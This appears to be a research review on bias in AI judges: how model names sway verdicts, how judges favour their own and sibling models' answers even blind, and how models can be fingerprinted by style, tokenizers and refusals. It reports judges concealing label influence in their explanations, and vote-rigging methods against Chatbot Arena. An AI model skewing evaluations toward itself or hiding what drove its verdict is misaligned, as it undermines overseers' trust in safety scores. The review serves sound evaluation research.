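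On some tasks the label hardly matters. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that AI judges' verdicts on logical fallacies were largely the same regardless of who was said to have written the argument, whereas people were fooled more easily by fallacies labelled as human-written. Judges have less discretion when spotting a fallacy than when rating a story, so this fits the idea that names matter most where the standard is loose. That can't be the whole explanation, because many AI judges will also have had more exposure to textbook fallacies than the people they were compared with.

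*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) separates a label's consistent effect from its effect on particular texts. Judges scored 90 texts 12 times under each of several labels, which appeared only in the file name. On average, the judges slightly preferred human authors to AI ones. The effect on particular texts was often larger, and it varied so much that it could hide the consistent effect. An average label effect near zero can therefore conceal large effects in both directions on individual transcripts, so a safety evaluator deciding whether one particular answer is dangerous can't rely on the average.

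The language of the instructions can reverse the effect of a name. In the code-review experiment, the author translated Qwen3.6-27B's instructions into Polish and Chinese and left the code and the tag unchanged. Adding a made-up model name raised the probability of merging by about 8 percentage points in English, but lowered it by 2 points in Polish and 3 in Chinese. A made-up name has no reputation, so some of the apparent reaction to a brand may be a reaction to seeing any name. To tell the two apart, researchers need an invented name as a control.

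### A pilot with many pairings

Label effects vary so much that a study can easily find one by testing enough cases. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) had seven judges score three models' answers to 58 questions, first anonymously and then with the model named. They report that the difference between the two scores, which they call the "identity gap", was negligible on factual questions but significant on politically sensitive ones. In one political subcategory, GLM 5.1 raised its score for answers by the Indian model Sarvam M by 7 points when the model was named (p = 0.025).

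Pardasani and Singh tested seven judges on three author models, which makes 18 pairings without self-scoring, and they tested each pairing separately. Even if names had no effect, 18 independent tests would produce at least one result below p = 0.05 about 60% of the time. Two pairings fell below that threshold on the subjective questions and one did on the factual questions. A standard correction for 18 tests (dividing 0.05 by 18) would require p to be below 0.0028, and the smallest value in either table is 0.0042. In their strongest political result, Llama 3.3 70B gave GPT OSS 120B an extra 1.56 points. That result rests on nine questions and would also fail the correction, with p = 0.0033. They also tested smaller subcategories, so the true number of tests is larger than 18.

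The direction of the gaps is no more consistent. Of the 18 gaps on subjective questions, ten are positive and eight are negative, close to what chance would produce. The printed formula for the gap also has the wrong sign. It subtracts the named score from the anonymous one, so a rise after the name appears should be a negative gap, but the paper reports such rises as positive. A reader who applied the formula to the tables would get the direction of every gap wrong.

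Pardasani and Singh call their work a pilot and say that studies with larger samples should correct for multiple comparisons. The pilot is reasonable evidence that the experiment is worth running at scale, but it can't support their claim that identity bias grows with political sensitivity. Their proposed remedy, a protocol that locks in each score before revealing the model's name, doesn't depend on that claim.

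### Judges seldom mention the label

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges' explanations disclose when a name affected their verdicts. If they did, evaluators could leave names visible and discard the affected verdicts. Six judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared responses in 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative writing, choosing the better response and giving a brief reason. Each response had a made-up label. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked the judges again.

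Researchers measured how much more often a judge picked the first response when that response, rather than the second, carried the favoured label. On creative writing labelled "human author" or "large language model", the difference was 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 16 for GPT-4o and 45 for Gemma 3 27B. This measure probably understates how many verdicts the labels changed, because changes towards the human label and changes towards the AI label cancel out. The judges mentioned the label in at most 2% of their explanations, and most judges never mentioned it.

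The explanations can also mention the author when the label had little effect on the verdict. When the labels gave the author's ethnicity, Qwen3 235B mentioned it in 46% of its explanations on factual answers, although the labels barely changed its choices. When the labels described the author as educated or uneducated, it mentioned this in 76% of its explanations on factual answers but only 13% on creative writing, where the labels moved its choices by 74 points. An auditor who searched the explanations for mentions of the author would flag many harmless verdicts and miss most of the biased ones.

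Part of the reason may be that the prompt asked for the choice first and the reason second. A language model writes its output in order, so the judge chose before it wrote any explanation. A judge that reasons at length before deciding might disclose more, as Deepseek Reasoner did in the Taiwan example when it wrote that a Chinese author would be expected to support the One-China principle. The judges in Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment are also old now, and none of the labels named a developer.

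Labels had a larger effect on creative writing than on factual answers, with average shifts of about 23 and 18 points respectively. No judge in these experiments scored a transcript for harm. Judging harm also involves discretion, so label effects there may be closer to those for creative writing, but the same percentages can't be assumed to apply.

### Why subtracting the bias doesn't work

Subtracting a standard amount from named scores works no better for AI judges than for medical assessors. In Chae and colleagues' main experiment, the "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on average. Subtracting 0.43 from every score with that label would leave about 0.22 points of bias in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's scores and overcorrect Llama 4 Maverick's by about 0.24. Subtracting the label's average effect on research proposals from their feasibility scores would increase the error, because the label had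 already lowered those scores. Real names have no consistent direction to correct in, because the same name can raise one judge's scores and lower another's, and the language of the prompt can reverse the effect.

To measure the name's effect separately for each judge, topic and language, the evaluator would have to score the same outputs without names, and could then use those scores instead of correcting the named ones. Estimating the correction on a sample and applying it to the remaining transcripts would save some work, but it would miss the effects that vary from text to text, which *Same Text, Different Filename* found are often the larger part.

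Hiding a model's name can also influence the judge. *Same Text, Different Filename* found that texts with no informative label often scored worse than texts attributed to either a person or an AI, and the judges in Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment ranked "unknown source" below every other origin. If every transcript in a comparison is equally anonymous, this penalty should mostly cancel out of the ranking, though it could still push a borderline answer below a fixed pass mark. It would not cancel out if an evaluator hid the name of an unreleased model but showed the other models' names.

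## Why AI judges favour their own answers even when names are hidden

### Eight models rank one another's answers

When Wang and colleagues hid the names from their five judges, about three quarters of the self-bias remained, but each model had contributed only one set of explanations. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) measured blind self-preference on a much larger scale in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. They had eight models answer each of 620 clinical questions that practising US physicians had submitted to the platform OpenEvidence. The models included two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family.

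The same eight models then acted as judges. Each judge received all eight answers to a question at once, in random order and without names, and was told not to guess which model had written each one. It scored every answer on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and ranked them from 1 (best) to 8 with no ties.

The main measure, *Answer Rank Bias*, compares the ranks that different judges gave to the same answer:

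Answer Rank Bias = (mean rank from the seven outside judges) − (rank from the answer's own model).

If outside judges rank an answer 4.0 on average and the model that wrote it ranks it 2nd, the bias is 4.0 − 2 = +2. Writing good answers doesn't by itself give a model a high bias score, because the outside judges will rank those answers highly too.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The two columns of average ranks below are calculated from the win rates and overall ranks that Ansari and colleagues publish. They differ slightly from the last column, which also corrects for the order in which the answers appeared.

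| Judge | Rank of its answers, outside judges | Rank of its answers, itself | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 |

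GPT-5.6 Sol usually ranked its own answers first or second of the eight, while the other judges ranked them just below the middle. The other figures are harder to compare because a model whose answers already rank highly with other judges has little room to rank them higher. Claude Opus 5 has a modest bias of +0.97, but the other judges placed its answers 2nd on average, so its bias could not have been much above 1.0.

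The opposite problem affects the Qwen models. A judge that ranked at random would give its own answers an average rank of 4.5. If the outside judges ranked those answers at 7.0, its bias would be +2.5 even though it favoured no model. Ansari and colleagues treat the Qwen results as a sign that even weak models prefer their own work, but a bias of +0.32 could just mean that Qwen 3.8 27B is a slightly erratic judge.

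Ranking also inflates the average bias a little, because a judge that moves its own answer up has to move others down. Part of the +1.22 therefore comes from the outside judges moving their own answers up. Compared with a judge with no favourites, the average bias would be about 1.07 positions.

The bias persisted when the setup changed. Without the five criteria, it was +1.26 on a sample of 100 questions. In 200 simulated consultations, where the models talked to an AI playing the patient, it was between +0.53 and +0.62, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

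Raw scores can make a judge look biased against its own answers even when it favours them. On the five criteria, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower (out of 5) than the outside judges did, yet it ranked them above 94% of the competing answers. It seems to have scored all answers harshly, but other models' answers more so.

### What happened when the names came back

Ansari and colleagues had the eight judges rank the answers to 200 of the questions again with the models' names showing. On those questions the bias was +1.24 with names hidden and +1.15 with names shown. The difference is small (−0.09, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to −0.04), and after correction for testing eight judges it was significant only for Claude Opus 5. *UDA* (2025), which proposes a method for correcting biased judges, likewise reports that large models favour themselves less when they see real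 names, but that smaller models favour themselves more.

Answer Rank Bias detects the effect of a name only when it influences the model's own judge differently from the others, so this result is about self-preference and doesn't show that names are harmless. Suppose every judge ranks an answer one place higher when it carries a famous model's name. The outside judges' average rank for that answer goes from 4.0 to 3.0, and the model's ranking of its own answer goes from 2 to 1. The bias is still +2, although the famous model has gained a place. Comparing each model's average rank with and without names would be a way to look for this wider effect.

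The measure also doesn't show which judge is right. If GPT-5.6 Sol noticed clinical strengths in its answers that seven other models missed, its bias score would still be +2.94. Only physicians could settle that, and their blinded review was unfinished when Ansari and colleagues published. Each model also wrote only one answer per question, and each judge ranked each set only once.

### Recognition, familiarity, merit and guesswork

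An early explanation was that judges recognise their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries and asked each model which one it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples to recognise their own summaries, which raised accuracy above 90%. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them, in a nearly linear relationship.

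Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation between self-recognition and self-preference doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. They ruled out some other explanations by training the models on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels. But a model that has just learned to pick its own summary from a pair may keep picking it when asked which is better, which would produce the same correlation.

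The rankings made with names shown are better evidence against recognition as the main cause. Names identify the judge's own answer, so if recognition mainly caused the bias, showing them should have increased it, but the bias fell slightly. A judge may favour its own answers less when the favouritism would be obvious, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges prefer text that is familiar to them, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by *perplexity*, which is how surprising a text is to a model. A language model gives a probability to each successive word (strictly, each word fragment), and for a text of *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ the perplexity is

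exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *pᵢ*).

A text's perplexity is 10 if the model gave every word a 1 in 10 chance, and 3 if it gave every word a 1 in 3 chance. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity because the model chose words it gave a high chance.

Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations on which people had already voted. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer to a rival's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival's. They define the bias as the difference between these rates, 0.52. Close calls, rather than favouritism, probably explain some of that difference. Voters chose GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so the few it lost were likely to be close, and any judge would agree with voters less often on close pairs.

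They then tested six open models and found that most favoured low-perplexity text more than people did. For four of the six, it made little difference whether the judge had written the text. They couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, so the familiarity explanation is untested on that model.

Familiarity would also lead a judge to favour closely related models, whose writing is likely to resemble its own. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their own family's two answers an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. They say this result can't separate a preference for the family from a preference for the exact model, because the average includes each model's ranking of its own answer.

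The two published figures allow a rough estimate of how much a judge favours its own answers and how much it favours those of its sibling, the other model in its family. If judges favoured only their exact model, averaging in the unbiased sibling would have cut the figure to about 0.61. It stayed at 1.27, which implies that a judge ranked its sibling's answers about 1.2 positions higher than judges from other families did, compared with about 1.4 for its own. This assumes that both judges in a family count equally.

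The blind experiment by Chae and colleagues also fits this explanation, since judges showed little or no self-preference when the material contained none of their own prose. According to *Beyond the Surface* (2025), the style of a response and the data used in a judge's later training both affect how strongly it prefers its own answers.

Sometimes a judge prefers its own answer because it is better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used maths, general knowledge and coding questions, whose answers they could check. In maths pairs with only one correct answer, when the largest Qwen2.5 model chose its own answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose that answer 86% of the time.

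Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong. The second matters more for safety evaluation, where the evaluator is looking for a model's failures. A judge that is the same model, or has the same weakness, will be least reliable on those failures.

Even that 86% may overstate favouritism. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to identify the right answer, and so may choose its own wrong answer for the same reason it would choose another model's. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only the extra votes for the judge's own answer, compared with the replacement, count as self-preference.

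On a general knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of being better and other models' wrong answers about 43%, a self-preference of 19 points. Across 37,448 comparisons, subtracting the figure for other models' wrong answers removed 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news summary experiment, they got the opposite result. GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries 47% of the time and for other models' inferior summaries 70% of the time. This is some evidence against the theory that GPT-4 favours whatever it recognises as its own, though the experiment used 104 examples and relied on GPT-5 to decide which summaries were inferior.

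The control could also remove too much. If the replacement answer came from a related model, a judge might favour it for its familiar style, and subtracting those votes would hide a real preference for the judge's own model family. Larger models also tended to keep more of their bias after the subtraction. Guesswork is also a poor explanation for the GPT-5.6 judges' rankings in the clinical study, because an unsure judge should rank its own answers near the middle, and these two ranked theirs close to first.

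### The dispute over size

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and AI descriptions of products, research papers and films, and found no detectable self-preference. After he allowed for how much the judges as a group liked each model's text, and how much each judge liked AI text in general, a model chose its own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). The models mostly agreed with one another. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

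The experiment could probably have detected an effect of five points but not one of two or three. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he notes that the question bears on his business. His result is hard to compare with the clinical one, mainly because the tasks differ. His judges always compared an AI text with a human one, so a general preference for AI writing could hide any preference for one model's writing. All five models are also from 2024 or earlier.

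Studies of newer models mostly find some self-preference, but it varies a lot between judges. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a test of models that handle images, had eleven models grade one another and found that all eleven favoured themselves, by 2.6 points out of 100 on average. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on scientific tasks, hid the names and measured the bias of two judges that were also contestants. Grok 4.5's bias was negligible at +0.11, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was +0.83, about twice the gap between first and second place on the leaderboard. Sol also ranked another GPT-5.6 model, Luna, second of nine models, while both other judges ranked it fourth.

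Sol has shown a large bias in two unrelated fields, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This doesn't mean every judge has one. Żatuchin cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which 20 judges compared pairs of equally good answers. Eight judges favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other answers.

### When the score is for safety

Few studies measure self-preference in safety scores. The most detailed is *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), which had three models respond to people in simulated mental-health, companionship and coaching chats. The same models then scored all 3,000 messages from 0 to 5 for qualities such as empathy and crisis handling. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored its own messages 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored their own about 0.12 points lower than the other judges did, which Keeman and Keeman read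 as mild self-criticism.

That reading is probably wrong for Claude. The comparison doesn't allow for how strict each judge is in general, and Claude was very strict. Over all the messages it scored about 0.64 points below the other two judges, but on its own messages only 0.12 below. *K-Bench* uses a formula that removes general strictness:

self-preference = (own score for itself − own score for others) − (peers' score for it − peers' score for others).

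The formula gives roughly +0.8 for Claude, +0.4 for Gemini and −0.1 for GPT-5.4 mini when applied to Keeman and Keeman's reported averages. Claude, which had looked self-critical, now looks the most biased. These figures aren't reliable either, because a strict judge has little room to mark down messages that deserve nearly full marks, and Claude's messages may have been that good. *Play Favorites* (2025) points out that a judge's raw scores can't reveal self-bias without an outside measure of quality, such as human scores.

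The clearer finding is that Gemini was lenient towards every model. It marked 9.7% of responses to a crisis as failures, while Claude marked 30.8%. It gave an exemplary rating to one response to a person who had the means of self-harm at hand. Its scores for crisis handling were nearly two points higher than those of a psychologist who scored a sample of the messages. But there was only one psychologist, who had helped design the test, and Keeman and Keeman were arguing for their own judge model.

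*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models respond to situations that put children at risk, such as requests for help with grooming or a child's growing dependence on a chatbot. The three judges were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and the panel graded responses from GPT-5.4 as well as other models. Failure rates ranged from 2% to 58%, so a small bias towards a judge's own responses would be very unlikely to make the worst model look like the best. It could matter much more when comparing two models with similar failure rates.

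### Choosing the judges

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) popularised using a panel of different models in place of a single judge. On a mixed panel, the other judges dilute each judge's favouritism. In the clinical study, GPT-5.6 Sol's own ranking counted for an eighth of its average, so a bias of almost three positions moved that average by less than 0.4.

That was still enough to change the order. Sol finished fourth with an average rank of 4.30, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. Without each model's ranking of itself, Sonnet moves ahead, with 4.47 against Sol's 4.67. Leaving out self-rankings takes little effort, and evaluators should do it by default.

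Excluding Sol may not be enough, since its sibling Terra is still on the panel. Żatuchin summarises two studies that measured favouritism within model families, excluding each judge's scores for itself. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Philipp and colleagues, who used physicians as the reference, found 6.6 points among GPT models and 11.5 among Google's Gemma models. An evaluator should therefore exclude the whole family, not just the exact model.

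Excluding models from judging their own answers creates a new problem if each model then faces a different panel, because a model that isn't scored by a strict judge will get better scores. *K-Bench* recommends either keeping contestants off the panel or adding enough neutral judges to outvote them. Good neutral judges are hard to find, however. Chen and colleagues found that models that do better on a task are also better at judging it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90, so in a comparison of the strongest models the best judges are usually contestants.

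Keeman and Keeman argue that averaging a panel's scores is unsafe when one judge misses failures. If two judges give a dangerous response a 2 and the third gives it a 5, the average is 3, so the response would pass if the pass mark were 3. This is a good objection to averaging, but not to using a panel. Taking the middle score would give 2 and fail the response, although this stops working if two of the three judges miss the same problem.

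Combining AI judges cannot remove a bias that they all share. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges from four companies pairs of answers with identical content, one with headings and bullet points and the other in plain prose. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. A panel of those four judges would agree with one another and still favour the formatted answers.

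Other remedies try to improve the individual judge. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned at length first. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their stricter control, however, the benefit was inconsistent and some Qwen judges got worse. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) describes a way to adjust a judge's internal activity while it reads, which reversed up to 97% of its unjustified votes for itself. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an outside evaluator couldn't use it on a closed model such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

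Of the remedies here, only a check against something other than AI opinion could also catch a bias that the judges share. For code or maths, the evaluator can run tests or look up the answer. Deciding whether a response is dangerous usually takes human judgement, and people disagree too. When a second parent re-rated 30 of the prompts in *CAREBench*, the two parents agreed on 78% of the verdicts. An evaluator would therefore need several people to grade a sample of the same outputs, including cases where the AI judges disagree. The model names should stay hidden from those people as well, or the label effect will return.

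## How evaluators can tell which model they are looking at

Graders can sometimes work out which model wrote a transcript even after its name has been removed. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on professional work such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks. Experts from 44 occupations ranked unlabelled pieces of work, some by human professionals and some by seven AI models. The researchers removed the models' names from the file names but left the style and content alone. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the experts may still have recognised some models, because OpenAI's often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

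Some of these clues reveal more than others. The word "Grok" identifies one of the seven models, while an em dash suggests only that the writer may be one of OpenAI's four, and human professionals use em dashes too. The footnote doesn't say how often the experts guessed correctly. Favouritism towards OpenAI would have been especially awkward because the company was comparing its own models with its competitors'. But Claude Opus 4.1 came first, so if the experts did favour OpenAI, it wasn't enough to put one of its models in first place.

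### Names, files and speed

The most obvious clue is a model giving its own name. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, researchers asked seven models "Who are you?" and got the right family or company name between 92% and 100% of the time. The models usually gave a family name such as "Llama", so their answers rarely distinguish two versions of the same model. A grader working from fixed transcripts can't ask, but the model may identify itself without being asked. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, notes that Gemini models may say they were trained by Google even after every model name has been removed from the prompts.

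A document's file name or hidden properties, such as the author field, can reveal which model produced it. An evaluator can delete these without changing the work. Software faults are harder to deal with. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained black squares until Patwardhan and colleagues changed the prompt. An expert who had learned to associate the squares with GPT-5 could have recognised its next PDF. Removing the squares before grading would have been unfair, because they were a flaw in the work.

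Evaluators who test a model through an online service may also see technical traces of its origin. In August 2026 an anonymous model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to models from many companies. 极客公园's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026) reports that users examined its error messages and its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the fragments a model reads. The most popular guess was that Ox Alpha was closely related to the GLM-5 series from the Chinese company Zhipu, which had not confirmed this when the article appeared. A matching tokenizer is a good clue but not proof, because a company can reuse another's public tokenizer.

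Response speed is a weaker clue. When another anonymous model, Union Alpha, appeared on OpenRouter in September 2026, one user complained that it was extremely slow, according to AI前线's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭* (2026). Users still disagreed about whether it was a GPT or a GLM model. Speed depends on the hardware and on how many people are using the service, so it might rule out a few candidates but is unlikely to identify the model. A grader who receives finished transcripts doesn't see the response speed.

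### Formatting and punctuation

The text of an answer can reveal which model wrote it. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues collected 11,000 answers from each of five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on 10,000 answers from each model. It correctly identified the model for 97.1% of the remaining answers, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

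Sun and colleagues removed, scrambled or rewrote parts of the answers and trained a new classifier on each altered set to find out what made the models identifiable.

| What the classifier saw | Correct, out of five models (%) |
|---|---|
| Full answer | 97.1 |
| Answer translated into Chinese | 91.8 |
| Answer reworded by another model | 91.4 |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9 |
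| Formatting only | 73.1 |
| One-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1 |
| First token (a word or part of one) | about 50 |
| Letters in random order | 39.1 |

The results for reworded and translated answers are slightly less alarming than they look, because each classifier was trained on thousands of answers rewritten in the same way. A grader who knows only a model's usual style would probably find the reworded version harder to recognise.

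For the formatting test, the researchers kept headings, lists, bold text and code blocks and replaced all other text with "xxx". ChatGPT tended to put its key points in bold, while many of Claude's answers had no bold text or headings. Asking models not to use formatting removes only these clues. In a separate test on four smaller open models, telling the models to write plain text lowered the classifier's accuracy from 96.3% to 91.4%.

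People who try to spot AI writing often look for em dashes. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted them in essays by twelve models from five companies. Most of the models wrote on ten everyday topics, once freely and once with an instruction to use flowing prose without formatting. In the free essays, em dashes ranged from zero for both Llama models to 10.6 per 1,000 words for GPT-4.1. The instruction removed almost all headings, lists and bold text, but GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words.

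Freeburg ran a second experiment on four of the models and added an explicit ban on em dashes. The table gives the number of em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.46 | 11.51 | 0.75 | 8.66 |
| No formatting | 0.19 | 8.20 | 0.15 | 4.75 |
| No formatting or em dashes | 0.00 | 3.86 | 0.00 | 1.57 |

The instruction to avoid formatting made some models easier to tell apart. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 both used em dashes heavily without the instruction. With it, GPT-4.1 used about four in a 500-word answer, while Opus usually used none.

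Em dashes also go out of date quickly as a clue. In 2025 an expert grading for GDPval could reasonably have linked them with OpenAI. By early 2026 GPT-5.4 used far fewer than Opus 4.6, so a grader still using that rule would have mistaken Claude's answers for OpenAI's. Freeburg, an independent researcher, had only about 10,000 words per model in each condition, and individual essays varied a lot, so the small differences may not replicate. Human writers vary too, from 0.33 to 17.12 em dashes per 1,000 words across eight published essays.

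In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges how they told newer models' writing apart. The judges associated GPT with curly quotation marks and a missing comma before the last item in a list, Gemini with a mix of curly and straight quotation marks, and Claude with spaces around its dashes. A human grader could easily overlook all of these.

### Word choice

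Sun and colleagues' classifier did nearly as well on shuffled words as on full answers, so much of the evidence is in which words a model uses and how often. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". A much simpler classifier that used only single words and two-word phrases was right 85.5% of the time.

Some phrases are conspicuous enough for a person to notice. GPT-5.2 kept using the phrase "not verifiable as stated" when it analysed political statements, and Dietrich gives this as an example of a fingerprint that remains after someone removes the names. Even a grader who doesn't know which company's model writes this way will soon realise that the same model produced several of the transcripts. A bad impression from one transcript could then lower the score of the next.

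### Refusals and the Chatbot Arena studies

Safety graders read many refusals, which seem to be particularly revealing. The Chatbot Arena study trained simple detectors to distinguish one target model's replies from those of 21 others. With the most revealing prompts, the detectors were more than 95% accurate for most models. Requests that violate safety rules were among the types of prompt that gave the highest accuracy. However, these figures don't separate the wording of a refusal from the decision to refuse. If the target model helped with a request that most of the others declined, a detector could have recognised its reply because it helped, rather than because of its style.

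The accuracy figure comes from tests in which half of the replies were the target model's, so guessing would give 50%. Suppose instead that each of the 22 models is equally likely to have written a reply, and that the detector is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the target wrote it. When the detector attributes a reply to the target, it will be right just under half the time. In a safety comparison between two models, where half of the replies come from the target, the same detector would be right 95% of the time. Reply length alone gave an accuracy of between 63% and 78%.

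A second study from January 2025, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025), used a classifier that tried to identify every model, not just one target. In simulations based on past votes, someone who could identify models this way could raise a chosen model's rank with hundreds of dishonest votes, compared with the first study's estimate of roughly a thousand. Both teams had warned Chatbot Arena in 2024, and its operators knew of no real attempts when the first study appeared. A blind safety evaluation has far fewer graders than Chatbot Arena has voters, so one grader who recognised and favoured their employer's model could have more influence.

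### Tool habits and content

An AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser, leaves a log of its actions. A grader might recognise a model by how it searches, how often it checks its work or what it does after an error. How well this works is unclear, and tool habits can change with the prompt. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a prompt that encouraged it to check its layouts as images, the share of agents that visually inspected their work rose from 15% to 97%. A grader who relied on GPT-5's earlier habit to identify it would no longer have recognised it.

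The least obvious clue to a model's identity is the content of its answers. Sun and colleagues' classifier identified the model correctly 58.1% of the time when given only one-paragraph summaries of the answers, written by another model. The summaries can have kept little of the original wording or formatting, so most of the remaining evidence was probably in the content.

The AI judges in Desai and colleagues' study also noticed that Gemini invented named sources and quotations in news articles, while GPT pointed out gaps in the evidence and left them open. They noticed that Claude's opinion pieces often granted an opposing point before answering it. An evaluator can't treat all of these habits as mere style, because a grader assessing honesty needs to see the invented quotations.

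Models are harder to identify when the task leaves them less to choose. In *Beyond Via* (2026), language models polished existing abstracts of academic papers, so the content was already set. A classifier told two models apart 80% to 90% of the time, but its accuracy fell to about 60% with four models. By contrast, *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) reports that a single response recommending brands can identify the system that wrote it, though the wording may have contributed as well as the choice of brands.

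### Classifiers, AI judges and people

Sun and colleagues had 10,000 examples from each model their classifier needed to recognise. An outside evaluator will have few or no examples from an unreleased model. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Who's Behind the Text?*, using four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. They trained the same type of classifier on the oldest version in each family, then used it to identify which family a text came from.

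A classifier trained to identify which model family wrote a text was right 99.6% of the time on the versions it had trained on and 72.0% on later ones. Its accuracy fell to 65.3% when the type of text and the system prompt changed as well. In that hardest test, Ko and colleagues' own method, which compares how probable the text would be if each family had written it, reached 74.3%. Guessing would give 20%, so a new version still resembles its predecessors quite strongly.

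Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on four sizes of Qwen2.5, it identified the right one only 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. An evaluator who can choose the prompts may do better than one who only reads the answers. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* cites an earlier tool, LLMmap, that identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from eight specially written interactions.

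AI judges can recognise models without any special training. In a November 2026 study, Desai and colleagues had each of 34 models from 11 companies write 25 stories, 25 news articles and 25 opinion pieces. Five AI judges then tried to name the model that wrote each text, without a list of candidates or access to tools. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| AI judge | Company, for texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Company, for texts from the other eight | Exact model, for all texts |
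|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

An evaluator who compares a Claude model with a GPT model should therefore assume that the strongest AI judges can tell which is which. These judges usually can't name the version. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, because judges tend to name an older model from the same company. But a company's reputation alone could produce a label effect.

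A verdict of "Claude" is less reliable than the first column suggests, because the judges also gave that answer for many texts by other companies' models. The judges were also asked directly who had written each text, whereas a judge scoring an answer for harm may not use its ability to recognize the author, or may use it without mentioning it.

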